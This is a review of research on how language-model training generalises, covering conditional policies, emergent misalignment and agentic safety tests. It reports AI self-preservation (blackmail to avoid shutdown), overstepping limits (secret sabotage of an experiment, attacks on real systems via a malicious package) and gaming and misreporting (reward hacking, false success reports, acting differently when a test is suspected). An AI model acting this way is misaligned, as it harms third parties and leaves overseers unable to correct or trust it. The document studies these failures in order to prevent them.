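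In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning answers about economics, written in dry academic prose. The model moved to the right on criminal justice and the environment, and its answers shifted even on everyday subjects such as food and holidays. The largest shifts were on ideological topics, while answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Holidays are about as far from economics as jigsaw puzzles are, so distance from the training subject can't explain the difference between them. The shift seems to depend on whether people's choices on a subject correlate with their politics, an association the model could have picked up in pretraining.

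To preview the effects of training with little compute, Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt. This usually showed the direction of the shift but underestimated its size on distant subjects. Fine-tuning sometimes produced a large shift even where the prompted examples had no effect.

### Closeness to harmful features

Li and colleagues' main distance depends only on prompts. Replacing every bad answer in the medical data with a good one would leave the centre and every test prompt's distance from it unchanged, but the model would no longer learn to give harmful advice. Like the divergences that compare only inputs, this distance may indicate where a learned behaviour will appear but not what the behaviour will be.

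Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, measured a kind of closeness that can take the content of the data into account. A language model represents more features, such as "medical question" or "threat", than its activations have dimensions. The features therefore have overlapping directions, an arrangement called *superposition*. When fine-tuning strengthens one feature, it also strengthens others that point in similar directions. In the simplest case, if training moves the activations by an amount s along a feature's direction, then

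change along another feature = s × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. A harmful feature with a cosine of 0.3 would get 30% of the change even if no training example called for it, and one at right angles would get none.

Minegishi and colleagues looked for this pattern in models from the Gemma, Llama and gpt-oss families, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into separate features. Features linked to data that causes emergent misalignment lay closer to harmful features than those linked to data that does not. The researchers then removed the training examples nearest to the harmful features. This reduced misalignment by 34.5%, far more than removing examples at random and more than removing examples that a language model had judged harmful. The filtering result supports their explanation more strongly than the distances alone, because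 it shows that filtering data by distance changes the model's behaviour.

Researchers can also predict which datasets will do harm without comparing activations. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model read each dataset and rate how strongly and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. They combined these ratings with how often each kind of failure had appeared in earlier training runs and how prone the model being trained already was to it. Given one case in which a failure emerged and one in which it did not, the method ranked them correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictions depended almost entirely on how strongly the dataset encouraged misbehaviour of any kind, and hardly at all on whether it matched the particular failure.

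A single harm score may also hide differences in behaviour that distance would need to predict. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. Two prompts at the same distance could get answers that are equally harmful but in different ways.

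The experiments on distance also cover few datasets. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that theories of such side effects, including Li and colleagues', need more examples than researchers have collected by hand. They used automated search to build 6,575 datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers who read the data identified a resulting behaviour in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model reached 86% without access to the trained model's activations, which gives distance-based predictors a baseline to beat.

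## Cues that let a model tell training from deployment

A model can treat two almost identical prompts in opposite ways if they differ in a detail it uses to decide what to do. A *conditional policy* behaves differently depending on a cue in the input. Suppose every prompt to an assistant begins with the year, every training prompt comes from 2026, and the assistant has learned to protect private data when the year is 2026 and to be careless with it otherwise. It makes no mistakes in training, but when one digit changes on 1 January 2027, it becomes careless with private data in every prompt.

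An assistant that ignored the year would do equally well in training and still protect private data in 2027. Measures that compare only the inputs give the same value for both assistants. Cues in real use may be much less explicit than a date. Recent models often suspect that they are in a test.

### Cues in ordinary training data

Developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate collections, such as one for writing code and another for correcting false statements. Each collection has its own style, so a model may link a behaviour to the style instead of to the situations that call for it. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found many such failures in released models. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it said this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. When given a list of suggestions for different kinds of weather, each beginning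 with "if", GPT-5.1 wrote a Python program.

An automated search found these prompts, so they don't show how often ordinary users meet such failures. But the failures were repeatable. When the researchers reworded each prompt in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version, the average failure rate in most experiments was still in the tens of percent. In Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public, they traced several failures to specific patterns in the fine-tuning examples.

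Grammar can also be a cue. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned models on facts from Wikipedia, using a different sentence pattern for each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre. A model with 13 billion parameters completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern. It still gave the expected answer 93% of the time when antonyms replaced key words. When the facts appeared in a pattern from another subject, accuracy fell to 40%.

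### Reinforcement learning on a mixture of policies

A language model can answer the same prompt differently on different attempts, so one model can behave like a mixture of several policies. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe such a model as

π(y|x) = w₁ π₁(y|x) + w₂ π₂(y|x) + … + w_N π_N(y|x)

Here πᵢ(y|x) is the probability that policy i gives answer y to prompt x, and the weight wᵢ is the probability that the model follows policy i. The weights add up to 1. In their idealised version, reinforcement learning can change the weights but not the policies. Each weight is proportional to e^(ηᵢ), where ηᵢ is an adjustable score, and training changes the scores at the rate

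dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − R)

where rᵢ is the average reward of policy i on the training prompts and R is the average reward of the whole mixture. With two equally weighted policies that earn 1 and 0, R is 0.5, so the first score rises at a rate of 0.25 and the second falls at the same rate. The researchers prove that every policy with less than the highest reward eventually loses all its weight. If two policies tie for the highest reward but start with different weights, the ratio between their weights keeps growing in favour of the one that started ahead. Behaviour outside the training prompts has no effect on any of this.

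To test the idea, the researchers built a model that mixed two policies, called Alice and Bob. Every prompt was a multiple-choice science question tagged either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answered questions tagged A and refused those tagged B, while Bob did the reverse. The researchers fine-tuned a small Gemma model on 1,500 examples of both, each beginning with the policy's name, until it chose each name about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning on questions tagged A, rewarding correct answers regardless of which name the model chose.

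After training on A, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions tagged A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions tagged B. Training on B instead made it answer as Bob and reduced accuracy on A to zero. The original model had scored 65%, so training on A seems to have changed which policy the model followed without much affecting its knowledge of science. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model showed the same pattern, rising from 46% to 92% on A and falling from 44% to zero on B.

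This experiment doesn't fit the complexity claim well. "Answer correctly whatever the tag" gets as much reward on A as Alice does, and it has a shorter description because it doesn't mention the tag. The original model behaved roughly that way before the researchers turned it into a mixture. Training on A did not restore this behaviour, probably because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time, and after fine-tuning the model hardly ever answered questions tagged B as Alice or questions tagged A as Bob.

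Explicit tags and names were not essential. In one control, the researchers removed the tags and used science questions and reading-comprehension questions as the two distributions. Reinforcement learning on reading comprehension raised accuracy on those questions from 17% to 34%, but accuracy on science questions fell from about 37% to zero. In another control, the policies had no names but reasoned in different languages. The English-reasoning policy answered questions from distribution A and refused those from distribution B, and the Chinese-reasoning policy did the opposite. Rewarding correct answers on B raised the share of Chinese reasoning on A from 40% to 95%, and accuracy on A fell from 55% to 11%.

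Regular retraining on recent tasks can fail to solve the problem when the cue is a date. The researchers tested this with three policies that answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The model at first mostly followed the 2024 policy. After training on questions marked 2025, it followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, and after further training on 2026, it followed the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout because none of the three policies was designed to answer questions from that year. The test shows that a model can succeed on each new year and still fail on the next, but it doesn't show that a real model would contain only policies with a cut-off.

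Barzdukas and colleagues present these models as proof that such failures can happen. They found it hard to remove several of the artificial features at once. The experiments do not show whether ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning produce anything like a mixture of neatly separated conditional policies.

### Training that fits two later behaviours

A model that follows instructions already has a conditional policy, because its answer depends on what the prompt asks for. *How do LLMs generalize when we do training that is intuitively compatible* investigates what happens to that policy when the instruction never varies in training. Most of the experiments used a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and had the same form:

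1. Start with a model that obeys a tag giving the language of the answer.
2. Train it only on prompts tagged English, with answers in English. "Obey the tag" and "always answer in English" fit these examples equally well.
3. Test it on prompts tagged Spanish, where the two rules call for different answers.

In the main examples, the model already behaved as required on at least 95% of training prompts before this training, so there was almost nothing to correct. The researchers counted the fixed rule as *transferred* if the model followed it on the test prompts and kept more than 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test.

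| Instruction in training | Instruction in the test | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| answer in English | answer in Spanish | ignores the tag and answers in English |
| answer in Spanish | answer in English | obeys the tag |
| answer in English, French or German, chosen at random | answer in Spanish | obeys the tag |
| answer in English, British English or Scottish English, chosen at random | answer in Spanish | ignores the tag and answers in some form of English |
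| mention plants | mention animals | mentions plants |
| mention elephants | mention cats | mentions cats |

Varied training data usually kept the model obeying the tag, but only if ignoring the tag during training led to large errors. A model trained on English, French and German would often answer in the wrong language if it ignored the tag, whereas one trained on three varieties of English could ignore it and still be nearly right.

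Fixed rules transferred most reliably when the prompt contained a *flag*, a value that selects between two stated instructions. One prompt told the model to write like a seven-year-old if x was below 0.9 and like an academic otherwise, and then gave a value for x. After training only with values below 0.9, the model typically wrote like a seven-year-old whatever the value of x. Using the year as the flag gave the same result. When the researchers removed the flag and told the model which style to use, the fixed rule transferred much less often. Similarly, training on direct requests to mention elephants did not stop the model from mentioning cats when asked, but in earlier experiments by the same team, a flag that selected between the two animals lost its effect after training.

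When the cue is a flag in the prompt, training and test prompts may differ by a single character. The researchers suspect that this similarity makes transfer unusually easy, and another of their tests supports this. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its work was scored, with a flag in the prompt permitting this, and tested it with the flag set the other way. The model kept exploiting the flaws, but did so much less when they reworded the test prompt.

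If similarity does have this effect, it counts against the divergence claim, because models most often stopped obeying the instruction, which was the intended behaviour, when training and deployment differed least. Similarity would have helped spread the habit formed in training, which was to give the wrong completion. Small differences between training and deployment protect the intended behaviour only if the model learned the intended rule in training.

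### Other influences on transfer

Adding unrelated examples of instruction-following did not prevent transfer, even when they made up 90% of the data. Warning the model in training prompts that other prompts might ask for the opposite also made little difference. The training method had more effect, as imitating answers written by another model, usually GPT-4o mini, caused transfer more often than reinforcement learning or training on the model's own answers. The other model obeyed the test instructions, so the trained model was not simply copying a fixed rule from it.

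The results also depended on which model wrote the answers, the size of the trained model (smaller ones transferred less) and the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each training update. In the team's earlier experiments, a learning rate a tenth as large could leave obedience largely intact even after 60 times as many steps. The learning rate doesn't change the distance between the prompts or the complexity of the two rules, so neither can explain that difference.

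A reader suggested that these models might be getting worse at following instructions generally, as models often do after training on text they did not write. The researchers therefore also required the models to keep more than 90% of their scores on difficult mathematics and on a separate test of instruction-following. Most of their conclusions held, and training on the model's own answers looked more effective than before because it did less damage to other abilities. The objection may still hold in some cases, since several runs at high learning rates did lose ability.

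### Attempts at an explanation

The researchers considered three explanations. The first is that training removes parts of the model that have no use on the training prompts. Suppose a model's output is b + a × flag, with b = 5 and a = 3, so it gives 5 when the flag is 0 and 8 when the flag is 1. If the flag is 0 in every training example, a has no effect on the error, and a penalty on large weights shrinks it to zero. The model then gives 5 whatever the flag is. But a large model has many abilities that it doesn't use on the training prompts, and most of them survived, which counts against this explanation.

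Another idea is that a fixed rule saves the model work. If every tag says English, the model doesn't need to read it. If the tags vary between English, French and German, the model has to read them, so it also obeys a tag for Spanish. This idea fits the language experiments well, but nobody has a way to measure before training how much work a rule would save. It is also unclear what counts as work when the model has to match another model's exact words as well as its language.

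The last explanation can be checked in advance by deleting the instruction from the training prompts and seeing whether the original model then predicts the training answers better. If it does, training might teach the model to act as though the instruction were absent. But this explanation can't account for transfer after training on the model's own answers, which the model already predicts as well as it can on average. The researchers also found no strong link between transfer and how the training loss changed.

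The researchers' best guess is that no short general theory exists, because small changes to the wording or the training data can reverse the result. They concluded this after many failed attempts to find one, but a better measure might still reveal a pattern in the results. The flag experiments already show one pattern that holds across many prompts.

### Swapping training and test

The two language experiments with a single tag are a direct test of the divergence claim. Write d(P, Q) for the distance between prompts tagged English and prompts tagged Spanish. Total variation, the HΔH-divergence and the angle between two average activations are all symmetric, which means that

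d(P, Q) = d(Q, P)

The intended behaviour survived training on Spanish but not training on English. If its survival depended only on a symmetric distance, it would have survived in both cases or in neither, so no such distance can explain the two results.

Some measures of divergence, such as the largest density ratio and the KL divergence, are asymmetric. They don't help here because no prompt carries both tags, which makes both measures infinite in both directions. The researchers suggest, after the fact, that Qwen's greater exposure to English might be responsible, and a defender could design a measure that accounts for the amount of English and Spanish in the model's pretraining data. But that measure would no longer describe only the difference between training and deployment.

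A fixed measure of complexity has the same difficulty. "Always answer in English" and "always answer in Spanish" are about equally long, and "obey the tag" is the same rule in both experiments. If the fixed-language rule is simpler than obeying the tag in one experiment, it should also be simpler in the other, so the complexity claim predicts the same outcome for both.

Complexity relative to the pretrained model could break the tie. If Qwen had been trained on 100 times as much English as Spanish, an efficient code would make the label for English about 6.6 bits shorter. For the idealised Bayesian learner, this would shift the odds towards English by a factor of 100, enough to decide between two otherwise closely matched hypotheses. However, nobody estimated this difference before training, and the same account would also have to explain why plants transferred and elephants did not.

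Even in the two-weight example, the result can depend on which flag value the model is trained on. If the flag is 1 in every training example, the data require only that a + b = 8. The smallest such weights are a = 4 and b = 4, so the model gives 8 when the flag is 1 and 4 when it is 0. By contrast, training with the flag at 0 made the model stop responding to the flag. The two inputs are equally far apart in both cases, but the model represents one of them with a 0, which removes b from the output.

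The language result is tentative because a rule that did not transfer might have done so with longer training. When the researchers repeated some experiments with the data in a different order, the number of steps before transfer varied by up to almost a factor of four. The effects are also not always asymmetric. Barzdukas and colleagues found equal and opposite effects for A and B, but they had built Alice and Bob as mirror images, and a pretrained model does not represent English and Spanish that way.

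### Constant prompts as a confound

Experimenters can create a cue by accident. Many studies put the same system prompt before every training example and then test the model with a different one. If the trained behaviour appears less often in the test, it may have failed to generalise, or the model may have learned to show it only after the training prompt.

The problem is especially relevant to *inoculation prompting*, a method for keeping an unwanted trait out of a model. *Inoculation Prompting* describes training a model on answers that are all in Spanish and capital letters, with a system prompt saying that it always speaks Spanish. When the prompt is removed after training, the model still writes in capitals but answers in English. The usual explanation is that the prompt already gets the model to answer in Spanish during training, so training does less to make Spanish a general habit.

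*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) shows that training a model with a constant prompt can reduce the trained behaviour when that prompt is absent, even if the prompt is unrelated to the behaviour. This happened in several of the paper's seven set-ups with irrelevant prompts, such as a statement about the rotation of Venus. Switching between two neutral prompts also had an effect. When tested with "You are a helpful assistant", models trained on harmful data under Qwen's default system prompt showed less emergent misalignment than models trained under the test prompt.

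Rewording the training prompt helps show how much of an effect comes from the cue. In one inoculation experiment, the training answers were both French and playful, and a constant request for playfulness was meant to stop the playfulness, but not the French, from generalising. It suppressed the French as well. Using thousands of different wordings of the request restored most of the French and only slightly increased the playfulness. In most other set-ups, rewording also brought back more of the unwanted trait, so part of the apparent benefit of inoculation had come from the constant wording. How large a part is uncertain, because rewording may also weaken real inoculation and each condition was run only once. In the set-up with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the traits generalise more, so the cue doesn't always reduce generalisation.

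The same mistake can make a harmful model look safe. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. A model trained on 90% insecure code gave harmful answers to standard general questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 25% when a system prompt asked it to format its answers as a Python string. Under the same prompt, a model trained on only 20% insecure code still gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time.

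A prompt can act as a cue even when it asks for the opposite of the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues used a system prompt that asked for obviously wrong answers to train GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions that way, then asked it general questions. When another model had written the wrong answers in the training data, prompts asking for right answers could also lead to harmful replies. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, only the original prompt led to harmful replies. Under that prompt, 11.6% of its replies were harmful, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's answers. A test that used only the reversed prompt would have found no harmful replies from the model trained on its own answers.

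## From training in conversations to agents that act

A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only if someone acts on it, but an agent can send an email, change a file or run a program without waiting for a person. An agent's inputs also differ from a chatbot's because it reads the output of its own tools, may work through hundreds of steps, and creates many of the situations it meets later, as the car in Bagnell's racing game does when it drifts off the road.

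When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the training in harmless behaviour consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that this had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for agents. In one version of the company-email test, the agent learns that the person about to shut it down is having an affair, and Claude 4 models sometimes used the affair to blackmail that person.

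MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) had already found the same gap in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models that learned to do this in coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated settings. Safety training on chat-like prompts then made the models behave well in chat, but they still misbehaved in agentic tasks, so their behaviour depended on the format of the task.

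### Why the models resorted to blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, training in other skills might have generalised badly, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with behaviour learned in pretraining. They think the gap is the main cause. Pretraining text includes many science-fiction stories about dangerous AI, so a model may treat the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continue it.

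A test in which the agent can sabotage cancer research gives this some support. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character. Misbehaviour was still common with the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the misbehaviour.

The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Further reinforcement learning made the models behave better, which suggests that training had not been rewarding blackmail. But that experiment used only *environments* (simulated training tasks) that targeted harmlessness, so it could not show whether training in coding or other skills had caused the problem.

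### Training close to the test and far from it

Anthropic's first remedy was to train on scenarios like the tests. The researchers generated *honeypots*, scenarios in which an agent can reach its goal unethically, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant refused to do so. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

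The team then generated new answers using a prompt with an extra instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, and deleted that instruction before training. In these answers, the assistant still turned down every unethical offer but discussed its values and reasons more. Training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

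Just 3 million tokens of quite different data did as well as the 85 million. In these conversations, the user faces an ethical dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by getting around oversight, and the assistant gives advice but takes no action itself. A crucial step in preparing the data was having Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrite the reply to fit it.

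| Training data | Misbehaviour with the weaker answers | Misbehaviour with the better answers |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots like the test, about 30 million tokens | 15% | about 3% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | 19% | about 1% |

The rows are not exactly comparable, because the datasets differed in size and the team improved the answers in different ways. But answer quality mattered much more than how closely the scenarios resembled the test. This fits poorly with the divergence claim, which implies that near-copies of the test should make the best training data.

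Training on honeypots lowered the failure rate on honeypot tests but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice misbehaved least overall on an older version of that audit. Among released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on honeypots and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the experimental models provide better evidence.

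A model trained on the honeypot transcripts could learn at least two rules: turn down unethical options, or turn them down only in scenarios that look like these. A test built on the same pattern cannot distinguish between the two, so a developer who trains on that pattern loses a warning sign and may gain little safety.

Training aimed at particular tests sometimes generalises beyond them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods to improve a model's scores on public safety benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, these tests looked for the failures that the training had targeted, which are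 easier to prevent than failures nobody had targeted.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Anthropic also tried training on documents before any chat fine-tuning, as Model Spec Midtraining does. Some documents discussed the constitution. Others were stories that showed AI characters behaving well and described their thoughts and reasons. The stories did not target blackmail or the other honeypots, and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users. Training on a large set of both kinds reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

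Kutasov and colleagues tested whether such gains last by giving several versions of a smaller model the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness. All but one had first been trained on documents, and those versions kept their advantage to the end. The researchers do not claim that training on documents would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards, and they tested mainly small and medium-sized models.

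### OpenAI's contrary result

OpenAI had obtained a very different result in March 2026. Its researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AI systems choose the aligned action. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which the AI systems choose the misaligned action, and a third on neither set. All three copies then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of showing aligned or misaligned choices from the effect of discussing AI behaviour at all.

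| Test | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions used in writing the documents | aligned documents gave the best scores and misaligned ones the worst |
| Multiple-choice questions from a textbook on AI safety | smaller differences |
| Seven tests in chat | similar scores after aligned and misaligned documents on five of the seven |
| Tests of agents, such as impossible coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat | no significant difference on average |

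The documents' effect faded as the tests became less like them, as the divergence claim predicts. Nobody measured how much each test differed from the documents, but few people would dispute the order. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents on the chat and agent tests. As it continued, scores improved on every chat test except blackmail, even though the training rewarded only correct solutions.

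### What could explain the disagreement

The two studies' results differ less on blackmail than on agents in general. OpenAI's copy trained on aligned documents blackmailed less than the copy trained on misaligned ones, and Anthropic's reported drop from 65% to 19% was also on a blackmail test. But OpenAI tested blackmail in a chat, and its agent tests measured other failures, such as cheating and falsifying logs. Training on these documents may affect whether a model plays the part of a threatened AI in a story without affecting how it handles a coding task it cannot complete.

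Part of Anthropic's gain might also have come from training on text about AI behaviour, whether that behaviour was good or bad. On the blackmail test and on one test of concern for human well-being, both of OpenAI's document-trained copies did substantially better than the copy trained without documents. The copy trained on misaligned documents did best on the well-being test. OpenAI suggests that the documents made alignment more prominent to the model, whatever the AI characters in them chose to do. Kutasov and colleagues' story experiment cannot rule this out, because it compared models trained on the stories with models that were not. A third group trained on stories about badly behaved AI would have tested this explanation.

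The documents also differed in content. OpenAI's described various fictional systems choosing between two actions, while many of Anthropic's described Claude's character in detail and gave reasons for it. A model could learn from OpenAI's documents that some AI systems behave well without concluding that it is one of them. Anthropic's models had a milder form of this problem, since they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

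The training that followed the documents may matter most. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training amplifies whatever a model already tends to do. In Barzdukas and colleagues' idealised mixture of policies, a policy that starts ahead keeps gaining if the other policies earn the same reward, but it eventually loses to any policy that earns more. Anthropic followed its documents with environments that reward harmlessness, so the behaviour the documents encouraged also earned more reward. OpenAI's later training did not give that behaviour a higher reward.

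This account is incomplete because, with rewards tied, the idealised mixture would have preserved the documents' effect in OpenAI's models, but the effect tended to disappear. Reasoning training may have changed the policies themselves, which the idealised version does not allow. Applying both kinds of later training to models trained on each set of documents would help settle this.

OpenAI has since had more success with reinforcement learning aimed directly at behaviour. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training had not covered. The disagreement therefore seems to be about one kind of document followed by one kind of training, not about whether good behaviour can generalise at all.

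### Broadening the training data

One proposal for filling any gap left by chat training is to train models on a much wider range of decisions, including whether to evade human control and what to do with an opportunity to gain power. The training would also vary details that should make no difference, such as the length and setting of the task. In terms of the density-ratio bound, this would give some probability in training to situations that previously had none.

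Even crude variety in training data can help. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more elaborate system prompts to ordinary harmlessness conversations. They left the users' requests unchanged, and the tools were of no use in answering them. Mixing in these conversations still made scores on the honeypot tests improve slightly faster during reinforcement learning.

Choosing what to vary is harder when the developer does not know about a gap. Suppose only 30 yes-or-no features of a situation matter, such as whether a person is watching or whether the action can be undone. These features can combine in about a billion ways, so a million training scenarios could cover at most one in a thousand of the combinations. Broad training can succeed only if the model generalises well from the combinations in its training data, which depends on its inductive bias.

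Critics of the proposal also point out that a scenario can no longer show how well behaviour generalises once the training data includes anything like it. Yet developers most want to train on the same decisions they most want to hold back for testing. Anthropic kept its honeypots out of the training of later models partly for this reason.

A related worry is that invented high-stakes scenarios look artificial, so a model trained on many of them might learn to behave well only when a situation looks like a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulation in which an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own states, and the agent's managers overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, for example by replacing a file with zeros and reporting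 a routine success. In 12 of the 20 runs, it remarked that the scenario might be a test. Sabotage was about as common in those runs (7 of 12) as in the others (4 of 8).

The same simulation shows that a good score on one test may not predict how a model behaves in another. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on Anthropic's blackmail and sabotage tests, but in this simulation it blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs. It told the team each time. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and used Opus 4.5 in the search, so 8 in 20 is not an estimate of how often this would happen in real use.

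### Varied training and reward-seeking

More varied training could also favour the wrong generalisation. OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for a model that represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework that breaks down a change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that produced it. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

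A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model trains for 10,000 steps, split evenly among its environments, and each step can strengthen a strategy by one point if the strategy earns reward in that environment. With 10 environments, a habit that works in only one can gain at most 1,000 points, while a strategy that works in all of them can gain 10,000. With 1,000 environments, the habit can gain at most 10 points, while the general strategy can still gain 10,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied training had to be for it to prevail, but enough variety could make up for a very low starting probability.

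Any strategy that works in every environment gains the same advantage, including skill at arithmetic and honest effort to do what the user wants. If every grader rewarded exactly what the designers intended, reward-seeking and the intended behaviour would earn the same reward, and varying the environments would not by itself favour either one. Reward-seeking earns more where a grader has a flaw that the model can exploit. If 1% of the 10,000 steps have such flaws, reward-seeking has an advantage on 100 of them, and adding environments without checking their graders could increase that number.

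Correct rewards would remove this advantage but would not expose a reward-seeker. Suppose a developer adds tasks that are impossible to complete honestly and rewards the model only for admitting failure. A reward-seeker that has learned what the grader rewards will also admit failure. No training input would distinguish it from an honest model, because a perfect reward-seeker does whatever earns the most reward on all of them. The two would behave differently only where the reward-seeker believes that no grader is involved, or that the grader rewards something the designers do not want.

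Experiments have not yet settled how often reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of reinforcement learning and used synthetic documents to teach each one that its grader and another authority, such as its users, preferred different things. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both experiments compared amounts of training, not how varied the training was, so neither directly tests van der Weij and colleagues' prediction.

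### Agents that took the real internet for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Each test was a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which a model must find a secret on a fictional company's machine. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

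The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It planned to publish a malicious software package under a name that a user in the exercise was expected to install, and after many attempts it uploaded the package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. The model mostly described its surroundings as a simulation throughout the incident.

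Anthropic said in July that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later judged that claim too strong, after several experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident in isolation, the copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

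The researchers also edited the evidence shown to the model and restarted it from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. Stronger signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

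A model in a similar exercise had been wrong about whether its target was real, but Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong about whether it had permission. It recognised that it had found a real company, whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, but assumed that the exercise included the company. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system denying permission cut the share of runs in which the model acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A firm instruction from the operator cut the share to zero.

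Training may have encouraged the first of these errors. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that concluded "this is a simulation" during training was often right. A model that avoids seemingly harmful acts unless it is certain they are harmless could therefore earn similar rewards to one that assumes nothing is real. If a simulation copied the internet perfectly, the divergence between the simulation and the real internet would be zero, but the same action would harm people only on the real internet.

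Anthropic's training records do not clearly support this explanation. In one group of computer tasks, the share of episodes in which Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying they were simulated fell from about 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. If training had rewarded the excuse, it should have become more common. Anthropic found no single root cause.

It did find that broader safety training helped. The researchers started from the same partly trained version of Mythos 5 as the released model and continued training with a wider set of environments that teach appropriate limits, such as tasks with a legitimate obstacle where the model earns reward only by giving up. The resulting model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the partly trained version. Anthropic had left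 early versions of these environments out of the released model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. The released model's training also penalised unnecessary questions, which may account for some of the difference.

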